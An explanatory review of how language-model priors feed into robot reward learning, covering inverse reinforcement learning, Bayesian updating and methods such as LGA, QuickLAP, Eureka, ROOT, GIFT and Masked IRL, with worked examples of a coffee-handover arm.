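# Language-model priors in robot reward learning: when they match human intent, and how to detect a mismatch before deployment

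## How does a robot learn what to value, and what is a prior?

Reward learning is the part of robotics and machine learning that tries to infer what a robot should aim for from what people do or say. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each state or course of action a number, and the robot learns by trial and error to make the total as large as it can. The rule is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is harder to write for household work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field and its older counterpart in economics, gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward to program. The robot instead infers the reward, often from a few demonstrations. Because a few demonstrations don't fully determine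 the reward, the learner has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Many recent methods take these assumptions from a language model, a system trained on large amounts of human text.

A robot arm has to hand a mug of coffee to a person across a table, with a laptop more or less in the way. The person guides the arm by hand through the movement once, along a path that bends around the laptop and comes in on the person's own side. They may have wanted to keep coffee off the keyboard, to keep the mug close to them the whole way, or simply to see the robot move in curves. The single demonstration fits all of these readings. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene with a Franka arm, in simulation and in the laboratory.

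### States, features and rewards

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. In the handover scene, it consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the robot passes through during the task, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person supplies to show the behaviour they want. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

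A robot could try to copy the person's policy directly. But Bobu and Peng point out in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that a robot cannot imitate what it has never seen, and that its errors compound once it drifts from the demonstrated path. A reward function transfers better to new situations. If the robot has learned that being close to the laptop is bad, it can plan a sensible path when the laptop is somewhere else.

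Rewards usually depend on *features*, measurable aspects of a state or trajectory. Hwang and colleagues used five for the handover: the mug's distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from the person's face, and the tilt of the mug. The simplest reward adds them up with weights:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × (total of feature 1) + w₂ × (total of feature 2) + …

Each total is the sum of that feature over all states in the trajectory. The weights represent the person's preferences. A positive weight means they want more of the feature, a negative weight means they want less, and zero means they don't care. Even if each of the five weights can only be +1, −1 or 0, there are 242 possible sets of preferences (3⁵, minus the case where all weights are zero).

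Inferring the weights from demonstrations is *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. It runs the usual problem backwards, from good behaviour to the reward that would make it good. For this the learner needs some account of how people's behaviour depends on their reward, and the account has to allow for people who demonstrate imperfectly. The standard one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average feature totals equal those of the demonstrations. Many distributions meet that condition, so they took the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the condition. It has a simple form:

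P(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times likelier. Roboticists also know the model as Boltzmann rationality. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, and counts mobile robots, cars and robot arms among its successes.

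To fit the model, the learner raises the weight of each feature that appears more in the demonstrations than the model predicts, lowers the weight of each that appears less, and stops when the predictions match the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues did this with GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for the predicted fastest route. So the model can learn some of people's preferences from their movements.

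### Why many rewards fit the same demonstration

A toy version of the handover shows where the method runs out. Suppose the person has only two paths to choose from, with these invented figures:

| | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time over the laptop | 1 second | 0 seconds |
| Time close to the person | 0 seconds | 1 second |

Here are three candidate rewards, each with one nonzero weight. "Take the shortest path" subtracts 1.1 for every second of movement. "Avoid the laptop" subtracts 1.1 for every second over the laptop. "Stay near the person" adds 1.1 for every second close to the person.

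Under "avoid the laptop", the straight path scores −1.1 and the curved path 0. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, the curved path is three times as likely as the straight one, with a probability of ¾. Under "take the shortest path", the straight path scores −2.2 and the curved path −3.3, so the curved path has a probability of only ¼. A person's demonstration of the curved path is therefore evidence for the first reward, because it is three times as likely under that reward as under the second.

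But under "stay near the person" the scores are 0 and 1.1, and the curved path again has a probability of ¾. Repeating the demonstration will never favour one explanation over the other, because the laptop and person features always change together on this table. The learner can shift weight from one feature to the other and still predict exactly the same behaviour.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper in which Ng and Russell set out the task, already addressed this problem. It begins by characterising the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues note that this set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Under the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations can provide evidence against zero reward. Zero reward gives the curved path a probability of ½, so each curved demonstration favours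 "avoid the laptop" over zero reward by 3 to 2. But when features coincide in the demonstrations, the model can't identify which of them the person values.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every path changes nothing. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which path is best, though the model then describes a more reliable demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a robot that needs a reward only to compute its behaviour can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

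The harmful kind consists of rewards that agree on the demonstrations but differ in later situations. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives an example very similar to the handover. A person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the robot learns "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". With coffee in the cup and only a laptop on the table, both rewards recommend the same path. If a phone is placed beside the laptop, a robot that learned "avoid laptops" carries the coffee straight over the phone. If the cup is empty, it still takes an unnecessary detour around the laptop.

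One way to resolve the ambiguity is to collect more varied data. If the laptop is moved to the person's side of the table, a path that avoids it leads away from the person, so a single further demonstration begins to separate the two readings. With enough variety, the data can resolve nearly all of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences for Google Maps that drew on 110 million trips. Nobody will collect that many demonstrations for a kitchen robot, and Hwang and colleagues remark that even a modest but diverse set is burdensome to collect. The other way is to add constraints or assumptions until the data single out one reward, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes as a common response.

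### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is what the learner assumes about the reward before it sees this person's data. In the cleanest case it is a probability for each candidate reward, and Bayes' rule states how the data should change it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual names: the *prior*, the *likelihood* (how probable the data are under each hypothesis) and the *posterior* (the probability of each hypothesis once the data are in). For two rewards A and B the rule is easiest to use as odds:

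posterior odds of A to B = prior odds of A to B × P(data given A) / P(data given B)

With several demonstrations the learner multiplies by one such ratio for each.

Suppose the prior gives "avoid the laptop" a probability of 5% and "take the shortest path" 95%, with no other options. The prior odds are then 1 to 19. As in the toy example, each curved demonstration is three times as likely under "avoid the laptop". One demonstration raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 14%, and a second raises them to 9 to 19, or 32%. The shortest path, which takes the coffee over the laptop, is still the more probable goal at this point. A third demonstration raises the odds to 27 to 19, or 59%, which makes the right goal the more probable one.

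The number of demonstrations the person needs to give depends on the prior. If the learner had started at even odds, one demonstration would have brought "avoid the laptop" to 75%. If it had started at one in a thousand, it would have needed seven demonstrations to pass 50%, and if it had started at zero, no number would have been enough. The multiplication assumes that each demonstration is independent evidence. Three near-identical movements from the same person on the same afternoon are probably worth less than a factor of 27.

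When the learner compares "avoid the laptop" with "stay near the person", the likelihood ratio for each demonstration is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many demonstrations the person gives. If the prior favours "avoid the laptop" 9 to 1, the learner still favours it 9 to 1 at the end. The source of the prior matters so much because the prior has the most influence where the demonstrations can't correct it.

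### What a language model adds

For a long time, engineers supplied the assumptions. They chose the features by hand and then often treated all weights as equally probable, which is neutral only among the features they listed. If nobody listed the laptop, its weight stays at zero.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start from the observation that people can learn a task from very few examples because they already have a good idea of what tends to matter. Much of that background knowledge is in what people write. Text often describes coffee ruining keyboards and scalding hands, but rarely describes anyone wanting a mug to travel in a curve for its own sake. A language model trained on such text can supply the assumption that coffee should be kept away from laptops, so the bend in the mug's path probably has to do with the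 laptop. The robot can then take the laptop into account even if no engineer anticipated it and the person never mentioned it.

This counts as a prior even if the model doesn't output a probability. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), for instance, the prior over weights is uniform, but a language model selects which features to include. Some methods also show the language model the demonstrations, so its answer mixes evidence with assumption. "Prior" here refers to the part that comes from the text.

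The same paper credits language models with "reasonable priors over shared preferences". Text is a guide to what people usually want, but the arm serves one person, who may want something different. Bobu and Peng imagine two users of a coffee robot, one who wants the coffee as fast as possible and doesn't mind a mess, and another who wants above all to avoid spills. Both may make the request in the same words. A single fixed assumption about speed and spills will suit one of them and fail the other, and knowing more about people in general does not remove the problem.

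### Match and mismatch

*Intent* here means how the person would rank the robot's possible behaviours, taking unstated wishes into account. The person in the handover may never have thought about phones, but they would rank a path over the phone below a path around it. A prior *matches* the person's intent when the reward that the language model favours ranks the behaviours in the same order as the person would, and any difference in order is a *mismatch*.

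Rankings are a better standard than weights, because two very different sets of weights can recommend the same thing in every scene the robot will meet. Whether there is a mismatch therefore depends on the scene. Suppose the person cares only about having the mug near them, and the language model favours "avoid the laptop". With the laptop in its first position, both rank the two paths the same way, so there is no mismatch. If the laptop is moved to the person's side, the rankings differ, although neither the person nor the model has changed. Mismatches also vary in severity. A reward that swaps the two best paths makes the arm do the wrong thing every time, while swapping two terrible paths that the arm would never take has no noticeable effect. Where chance plays a part, the ranking has to cover policies as well as single paths. The choice between a quick policy with a 1% risk of a spill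 and a slow one with none depends on how much worse a spill is than a delay, which the order of the individual outcomes doesn't settle.

A mismatch is also different from an inability to carry out the task. If a weak gripper lets the mug slip onto the keyboard, the reward may have ranked that outcome last, as the person would. Conversely, an arm with perfect motor control and a mismatched reward will carry the mug smoothly over the laptop, and an observer who checks only whether the mug arrived will record a success. An evaluator can separate the two problems by testing the reward independently of the arm's skill. Hwang and colleagues take pairs of ready-made trajectories and count how often the learned reward ranks the same one higher as the true reward does, so a weak grip cannot lower the score. This test requires someone to know the true reward, which is easy in a simulation where the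 experimenters wrote it. When a real person has just guided the arm around the laptop, the true reward is unknown and has to be inferred.

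## In what forms does a language model's prior enter the reward?

In the Bayes example above, the prior was a probability for each candidate reward, but language models rarely supply one in that form. Designers usually ask the model a narrower question, such as which objects matter for an instruction or how far a weight should move, and build the answer into the reward at a particular point. Where the answer enters determines how a wrong answer affects the robot and whether the person's later behaviour can still correct it.

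### Choosing what counts

The simplest question is which parts of a scene have anything to do with the task. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, put it to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023. Their method, language-guided abstraction or LGA, has three steps. Software describes the scene in text, as a list of objects with their colours and positions. The language model receives the list together with the instruction and selects the entries that matter. The software then rebuilds a picture from the selected entries, with ones at the pixels of relevant objects and zeros everywhere else. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, write the steps as a single formula:

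simplified state = C⁻¹( LM( C(s), ℓ ) )

Here s is the state, ℓ is the instruction, C is the captioning software, LM is the language model's selection, and C⁻¹ maps text back to a picture.

The LGA experiments used a simulated tabletop with 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. For each type and each colour or texture, GPT-4 received the command and gave a final answer of yes or no on whether the target object could have that property. A command about one object takes 110 questions. The robot then learned to imitate 10 to 50 demonstrations, which it saw only through the simplified pictures. Whatever the number of demonstrations, it succeeded more often than robots that imitated from the full picture. The robot did about as well when 18 people chose the relevant features by hand, but they took far longer than when they started from GPT-4's answers.

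Peng and colleagues also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After one demonstration of each task, Spot could fetch fruit and throw away drinks with new objects on the table. Most of its failures came from the captioning step. If the captioning software can't describe an object, the language model receives no information about it, so a better language model wouldn't help.

LGA trains a policy by imitation and has no reward function. Masked IRL applies the idea to reward learning, where the selection acts on the weights. In the strictest form of selection, a feature left off the list gets a weight of zero. This gives zero prior probability to every reward that depends on the feature, so demonstrations can't restore the feature's weight.

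LGA's mistakes are therefore likely to be omissions. Peng, Bobu and colleagues describe a person who says "throw away the can" and also wants the robot to steer clear of electronics. Nothing in the command points to the drill or the laptop on the table, so LGA drops both, and the robot learns a policy that can't take them into account. GPT-4 also made more obvious mistakes. Given a command to bring a letter, it accepted A, E, G, M, R and T but left out V. For "a vowel that has multiple colors on it", it accepted plain yellow.

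Leaving out V would do more harm than including yellow, because a robot that relies on the list couldn't see the letter. An unnecessary yellow only gives the learner one more thing to consider, and enough demonstrations can teach it that yellow doesn't matter. A designer who is unsure of the model should therefore prefer a list that is too long. The designer can also give the learner the original picture alongside the simplified one. In the LGA experiments, robots trained this way could see whatever the language model had left out, and they still coped better with new colours and distracting objects than an imitation learner without the simplified picture.

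### Setting weights

A robot that knows a laptop matters still doesn't know how much it matters, or whether the person wants the mug nearer to it or farther away. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, also asks a language model for the size and direction of the change. A person interrupts a moving robot by pushing its arm or turning a steering wheel, and speaks at the same time. The physical correction is precise, but it is as ambiguous as a single demonstration. For example, a swerve around a traffic cone also takes the car out of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle.

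QuickLAP calls the language model twice. The first call supplies the person's words, a description of the environment, the current weights, and how the push changed each feature. The model returns an attention mask with a 1 for each feature the words concern and a 0 for the rest. The second call supplies the same information plus the mask, and the model returns a proposed weight change and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each feature. If the person says "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, the model might mark both and propose small changes with moderate confidence. "Stay away from cones" should produce a large change with high confidence for the cone alone.

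The update rule combines these answers with the push. It treats each feature separately, so one feature is enough to derive it. Let x be the unknown change in the feature's weight, and Δ the amount by which the push changed the feature's total. Three terms enter the logarithm of the posterior:

- The push contributes approximately xΔ. Under the Boltzmann model, people push towards trajectories with a higher reward, so a push that increased the feature is evidence for a higher weight.
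- The prior contributes −x²/(2v), a bell curve centred on no change. Its variance v is large if the mask is 1 and close to zero if the mask is 0.
- The words contribute −(μ − x)²/(2s), where μ is the language model's proposed change. QuickLAP treats μ as a noisy measurement of x. Its variance s shrinks to zero as the confidence approaches 1 and becomes very large as it approaches 0.

The most probable x lies where the slope of the sum is zero:

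Δ − x/v + (μ − x)/s = 0

Solving for x gives

x = [v/(v + s)] × μ + [s/(v + s)] × vΔ

The quantity vΔ is the change the learner would make from the push alone. So the rule is a weighted average of the language model's proposal and this change, with the weights set by the model's confidence.

The numbers in this handover example are invented. Suppose the person pushes the arm onto the curved path, which increases both its distance from the laptop and its closeness to the person by 1, and suppose v is 1 for a marked feature. From the push alone, both weights rise by 1, so the push doesn't show which feature the person cares about. If the person also says "mind the laptop", the language model marks only the laptop and proposes raising its weight by 2, with a confidence that makes s equal to 0.25. The laptop's weight then rises by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. For closeness to the person, v is perhaps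 0.01 and there is no confident proposal, so its weight rises by only about 0.01.

They can also settle it wrongly. If the person had said "careful!" and meant that the mug should stay near them, a model that proposed the laptop would have produced the same update. The push fits both readings equally well, so it can't prevent this. The rule also assumes that the language model's proposals are right on average and that its confidence is meaningful. Abi Nader and colleagues call explicit calibration an open challenge. The damage from a bad proposal depends on its confidence. At a confidence of 1, s is zero and the push drops out of the formula.

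Later corrections can still repair the reward. When the person says nothing, the rule reduces to the push-only update (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The prior is also rebuilt from the current weights each time, with a width that depends only on the mask, so old errors don't become harder to correct. In the example, two silent pushes in the opposite direction would more than cancel the 1.8. But if the person says "careful!" again, the model may repeat its mistake.

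The simulations scaled the learned and true weights to the same length and reported the mean squared difference between them. For an arm carrying an object around an obstacle, the error was 0.102 when it learned from pushes alone, 0.100 when language was used only for the mask, and 0.044 with the full rule. That is a reduction of about 56%, less than the "over 70%" in the paper's abstract. In a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, the error fell much further, from 0.594 to 0.076. But the language model's proposals did just as well without the push in the formula, with an error of 0.043 for the arm and 0.202 in the hardest driving scene, where the full rule's error was 0.206. Even this variant had some physical evidence, because the model's prompt still included the effect of the push.

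Twelve expert users produced a similar result with a Franka arm. Both variants with language beat pushes alone, and they performed about equally. The result was different for fifteen non-experts in a driving simulator, whose error was significantly lower with the full rule (0.46) than with the steering wheel alone (0.58) or the language model's proposals alone (0.57). They also found the full system more understandable and more collaborative than the steering-only one, though not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Simulated drivers had used phrases that corresponded to features, such as "avoid the obstacle", while real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle.

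For ordinary speech, the language model's interpretation alone was no better than the movement alone, and the benefit came from combining them. The study was small, and its 15 participants, many with a technical background, taught a driving style that the experimenters had shown them. It therefore measures how well QuickLAP conveys an assigned goal. An assigned goal is easier to score than a person's own preferences, but it leaves out the wishes they would never think to mention.

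### Writing the reward as code

LGA and QuickLAP both need someone to provide the features. A language model can also write the whole reward function as a program, choosing the features, the weights and the formula at once. This is appealing because rewards are hard to tune by hand. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 92% of practitioners relied on manual tuning and 89% reported suboptimal rewards.

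The approach dates from 2023, when three systems appeared. Language to Rewards has the model translate an instruction into a structured specification of the reward. Text2Reward has the model write executable code from the goal and a compact description of the environment. A person can watch the result and describe what went wrong, and the model revises the code. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes how Eureka automates much of this loop. The language model, often with the simulator's source code in its prompt, writes a batch of candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on the candidates, summarises how training went, and sends the summary back to the model with a request for better rewards. Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks, and they taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

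People can read reward code. Its typical mistake is to reward something easy to measure instead of what the person asked for. Suppose the instruction is to trot, and the program adds points for forward speed and subtracts points for tilting and energy use. Each term is sensible, but none specifies how the legs should move. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones. It earns a high reward for moving forward, and its training curve looks healthy, but it isn't trotting. They call the difference between the wanted and the learned behaviour the *behavioral gap*.

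More recent systems focus mainly on searching for a better reward program. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrange successive rewards in a tree and use Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most trials on promising branches while still sampling the others. They tested it on 17 low-level control tasks. ROOT, from October 2026, also keeps a tree, in which each entry holds a reward program, the policy trained on it and a description of how that policy moved. A video model writes the description from recordings of the robot. Language models acting as proposer, critic and strategist then choose which earlier program to revise and how.

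Sadikoglu and colleagues ran the older systems and their own, ROOT, with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison helps show how much depends on the procedure around the model. For a simulated Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot, the instruction for a canter specified the order in which the feet should land. The score was the share of strides with the right pattern, reduced if the robot fell. It was 0.8% with Eureka's reward, 1.4% with Language to Rewards', 68% with Text2Reward's and 71% with ROOT's. The model had the correct description in every case, so the failures arose in turning that description into the reward used for training, not from ignorance of what a canter is. The exact ranking is less certain, because the three random seeds behind each figure repeat only the test of one finished policy. Another search for a reward might have produced a different result.

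The same experiments suggest that the model's unaided guesses work poorly for this kind of task. ROOT averaged 51% on three difficult gaits, but only 11% without the record of earlier attempts, so most of its success came from seeing how earlier rewards had performed. When it also lost the video descriptions, it averaged 2%. One of ROOT's policies kept its trot on a physical Go2, with diagonal pairs of legs alternating correctly. Human judges preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons with the other systems, a weaker result than the scores might suggest.

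Feedback of this sort can override a bad program, but it is about the instruction, so it helps with an unstated preference only if the person takes part in the loop. Some systems also use other data. R\* (2025) has the language model write the structure of the reward and learns its numerical parameters from comparisons between trajectories. ELEMENTAL (2025) applies IRL to features that the model has generated, so a person's demonstrations also shape the reward. In both systems, the data can more easily correct a weight than add a missing term.

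### Carrying a learned reward to new scenes

A reward can fit its demonstrations well and still not give sensible values when the objects change. GIFT, the method behind the coffee-and-phone example, uses a language model at that point to change the reward's input, without changing the learned reward itself.

The first call to the language model concerns intent. GPT-4o receives trajectories that the person preferred, paired with others from the same scenes that they did not, such as the shortest path. It gets them as tables of feature values with an explanation of each feature. From the contrast it returns a short phrase, for example "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, a second call supplies this phrase and asks which of them should play the part of an object from training. Amin and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that has learned to pack paintbrushes and now faces molding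 clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The model assigns the clay to the paintbrushes' role and labels the other two distractors. The robot then scores a plan to pack the clay exactly as it would have scored the same plan with a paintbrush:

reward of the new trajectory = R( trajectory with new objects replaced by their training counterparts )

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, by counting how often the reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping a spill. The competing methods matched objects by the similarity of their pictures or descriptions, so they could confuse a paintbrush with a broomstick because the two look alike, or with a toothbrush because the names are similar. A language model without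 the inferred intent missed many relevant objects, which suggests that general knowledge about objects was not enough without the evidence from the demonstrations.

On a physical Franka arm, GIFT inferred the intent from real demonstrations, and its reward was used to choose among four ready-made trajectories, each with a different unseen object. The reward favoured packing the molding clay over unrelated objects, and for a person who stored valuables it favoured an iPhone. These trials show that the ranking works with real demonstrations, but they don't test whether the robot would find a good trajectory by itself.

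GIFT's weak point is the phrase the language model chooses to describe the person's intent. Demonstrations with a brush and a canvas fit "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" equally well, but under the second phrase molding clay is a distractor. The choice determines how the robot treats every later object, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may vary its level of abstraction unpredictably. If the model takes a phone for a distractor in the coffee task, the robot treats it as harmless, even though the learned reward was right about laptops. GIFT has no calibrated confidence and can't abstain. It also doesn't revise the reward after deployment, so a correction from the person would change nothing unless it led to a new intent.

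### Scoring video

A fifth form is a visual reward model, such as Robometer or RoboReward, which takes images or video of the robot together with the instruction and returns a score that can serve as the reward. Its assumptions about good behaviour are spread through its parameters rather than written in an explicit list, program or phrase, so people can't read them as they could read code.

The comparison in ROOT gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. Three video models, given some facts from the simulator, rated the finished policies from 1 to 5 for posture and coordination. A policy trained with a version of LAPP, which learns from a language model's preferences between trajectories, got 3.94 for its trot and 0% on a measure computed from the simulator. The trot from Language to Rewards got 4.61 and 9.8%, while Eureka's got 4.67 and 80%. The simulator's measure multiplies survival,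 speed, foot contacts and smoothness, so a robot with a good-looking trot can score badly because its speed is wrong. But training on the video scores would barely have favored Eureka's policy over the one from Language to Rewards, since the two differed by only 0.06 points.

### The forms compared

| Form | What the model returns | Effect on the reward | Likely mistake | Can later data overrule it? |
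|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what counts (LGA) | Yes or no for each feature | Excluded features have no influence | It omits something the person cares about | Not if the learner never sees the feature; yes if it also gets the full state |
| Setting weights (QuickLAP) | Mask, proposed change, confidence | Weights move towards the proposal | It is confident about the wrong feature | Yes, through further corrections |
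| Writing code (Eureka, ROOT) | A reward program | The program is the reward | It rewards an easy substitute | Yes, if training results or a person's feedback reveal the fault and prompt a rewrite |
| Carrying over to new scenes (GIFT) | An intent and a role for each new object | New objects inherit the old ones' value | Its intent is too broad or too narrow | Not without inferring the intent again |
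| Scoring video | A score | The score is the reward | It gives a high score to behaviour that only looks right | Only through retraining or a second measure |

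## When does the prior match what the person wants?

A language model's assumptions can match what a person wants in some respects but not others, even within a single task. How often they match depends on at least four things: how clearly the person has put the request, whether the wish is common or personal, whether the robot has to learn what matters or how much it matters, and how thoroughly written text covers the setting. The most detailed measurements concern clarity and come from Masked IRL, the method behind the handover scene.

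### Turning an instruction into a relevance mask

Masked IRL learns one reward for many preferences. Its reward, r(s | ℓ), depends on the state s and the instruction ℓ, so the same neural network can score a path under "stay away from the laptop" and under "keep the cup upright". Masked IRL trains this network on demonstrations paired with instructions, and its basic training rule is the maximum-entropy rule. With few demonstrations, a network like this tends to learn coincidences in the data. If the laptop was on the left in most of them, the reward may favour the right side of the table.

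To prevent this, Hwang and colleagues ask GPT-4o which of the 19 numbers in the state are relevant to the instruction. The prompt lists each number and its meaning. GPT-4o goes through them one at a time and returns a *relevance mask*, a list with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has six ones, three for the hand's coordinates and three for the laptop's.

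The learner can use the mask in two ways. A *hard mask* sets the irrelevant numbers to zero before the reward network receives them, so a wrong zero is permanent. A *soft mask*, which Masked IRL uses, leaves the state whole and adds a penalty during training:

masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) |

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise between 0 and 1 added to that number alone. The factor (1 − mⱼ) switches the penalty off for relevant numbers. For the others, the loss rises whenever the noise changes the reward. The full objective is

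total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (10 in the simulations, 1 on the real arm).

The soft mask works as a prior in the sense of Bayes' rule. The IRL loss is minus the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so minimising the total is the same as maximising

log P(demonstrations given reward) − λ × masking loss

Up to a constant, this is the log of the posterior when the prior probability of a reward is proportional to exp(−λ × masking loss). A reward that depends on a masked number is therefore less probable under this prior, but still possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, noise on number j changes it by |wⱼ|/2 on average, so the learner keeps wⱼ at zero unless a nonzero weight improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than it increases the penalty.

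In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 40 of the 242 possible preferences and then adjusted it to 30 new ones. They compared the soft mask with a hard mask and with a network that received the instruction but no mask. To reach a comparable score, the network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data as Masked IRL, and the hard mask needed up to 33% more. When they supplied perfect masks, both kinds of masking beat the network without one. With GPT-4o's imperfect masks, hard masking did poorly, especially when there were many demonstrations, probably because the mask had deleted information that the extra demonstrations held.

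In the physical test, two experts guided a Franka arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. Hwang and colleagues then used each learned reward to choose one of a set of recorded trajectories, and computed the *regret*, the true reward lost by following that choice instead of the best one. Regret was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks than without a mask, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. If the unmasked network's regret is 100, GPT-4o's errors raise regret from about 41 to about 55, so nearly three quarters of the regret left with its masks would remain without those errors.

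### Clear and vague instructions

Two scores describe the masks themselves. *Precision* is the share of numbers marked relevant that really are relevant. *Recall* is the share of relevant numbers that the mask marks. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column below converts the averages into a rough count for an instruction like "stay away from the laptop", where six of the 19 numbers matter.

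| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 | If six numbers matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 | 6 found, 1 or 2 extra |
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 | 5 or 6 found, about 5 extra |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 | 5 or 6 found, about 2 extra |

When the instruction was clear, GPT-4o never left out a relevant number. Its only mistake was to include irrelevant ones, which does less harm here than omitting relevant ones, as was also true of LGA's lists. With an extra number, such as the table's height, the robot needs more data, and if data are scarce it may learn a coincidental pattern. If the laptop's position were omitted instead, a hard mask would make the reward the same wherever the laptop stands. With a soft mask, a consistent pattern of detours could still outweigh the penalty.

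Vague instructions mainly lowered GPT-4o's precision. Hwang and colleagues made instructions vague by leaving out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table"). Given "Stay away", GPT-4o marked much of the scene, including 91% of what mattered, but nearly half of what it marked was irrelevant.

Masked IRL then uses the movement to try to recover the words missing from the instruction. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration as a table of 19 numbers at each of 21 moments, and the shortest path between the same two endpoints. It is asked for a fuller instruction that explains why the person departed from the shortest path. In the handover scene, the curved path takes the mug farther from the laptop and nearer to the person. The path alone doesn't show which difference the person intended, and "stay away" alone doesn't specify what to avoid, but together they indicate that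 the mug should stay away from the laptop. With the same path, "stay close" would refer to the person.

GPT-5's answer included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, and it usually offered only one. A wrong clarification can be worse than a vague instruction. For example, "stay away" produces a broad mask that probably includes the laptop, whereas "stay away from the table" produces a mask of the wrong object. This may be why recall fell slightly after clarification, from 0.910 to 0.882, even though a caption in the paper describes an improvement on every measure. The drop is small enough to be chance, but precision rose by much more than it varied between runs.

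Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher on new preferences than the unmasked network with vague instructions. This somewhat overstates the benefit of clarification, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the instructions from the most accurate round. They also tested that step only on preferences about a single object.

All of these results concern how the wording of an instruction is interpreted. The experimenters wrote the true reward first and built the instruction from it, so a recall of 1.000 shows that GPT-4o can tell what a clear sentence refers to, but not that it can anticipate an unstated wish, such as the one about electronics that LGA missed. The masking loss would discourage the reward from depending on anything GPT-4o left out.

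### Common wishes and personal ones

When a person leaves a wish unstated, the robot relies on what the language model assumes about people. The early argument for this was that common sense covers many such wishes. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a robot tidying a desk that has an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone, and GPT-4 could reach the same conclusion if it had a good description of the car. But when the researchers asked people how to tidy 308 objects photographed on real desks and counters, the annotators agreed only 67% of the time on average. The researchers suggested that a robot may sometimes have to ask its user.

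*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely recent language models agree with people about what a companion robot should do. It described 210 household situations, each with a set of possible behaviours such as offering comfort, staying quietly nearby or returning to the charger. One hundred people marked the behaviours they found appropriate or inappropriate and chose the one they would most want. Seven language models answered the same questions, each under 16 personality descriptions, and the researchers counted the answers as votes.

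The behaviour with the most votes from GPT-5.6-sol was the person's first choice in 41% of cases, compared with about 10% for a random choice. The person had marked the model's choice as appropriate in 81.5% of cases and as inappropriate in 11.7%. So the prior was fairly good at avoiding what people don't want but much weaker at finding what they want most. One question shows that most people can find a behaviour appropriate even when few would choose it first. In it, a robot with a low battery has a task in about 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 12 thought it appropriate for the robot to keep someone quiet company in the meantime, but only one put that first, while 11 preferred that it go and charge.

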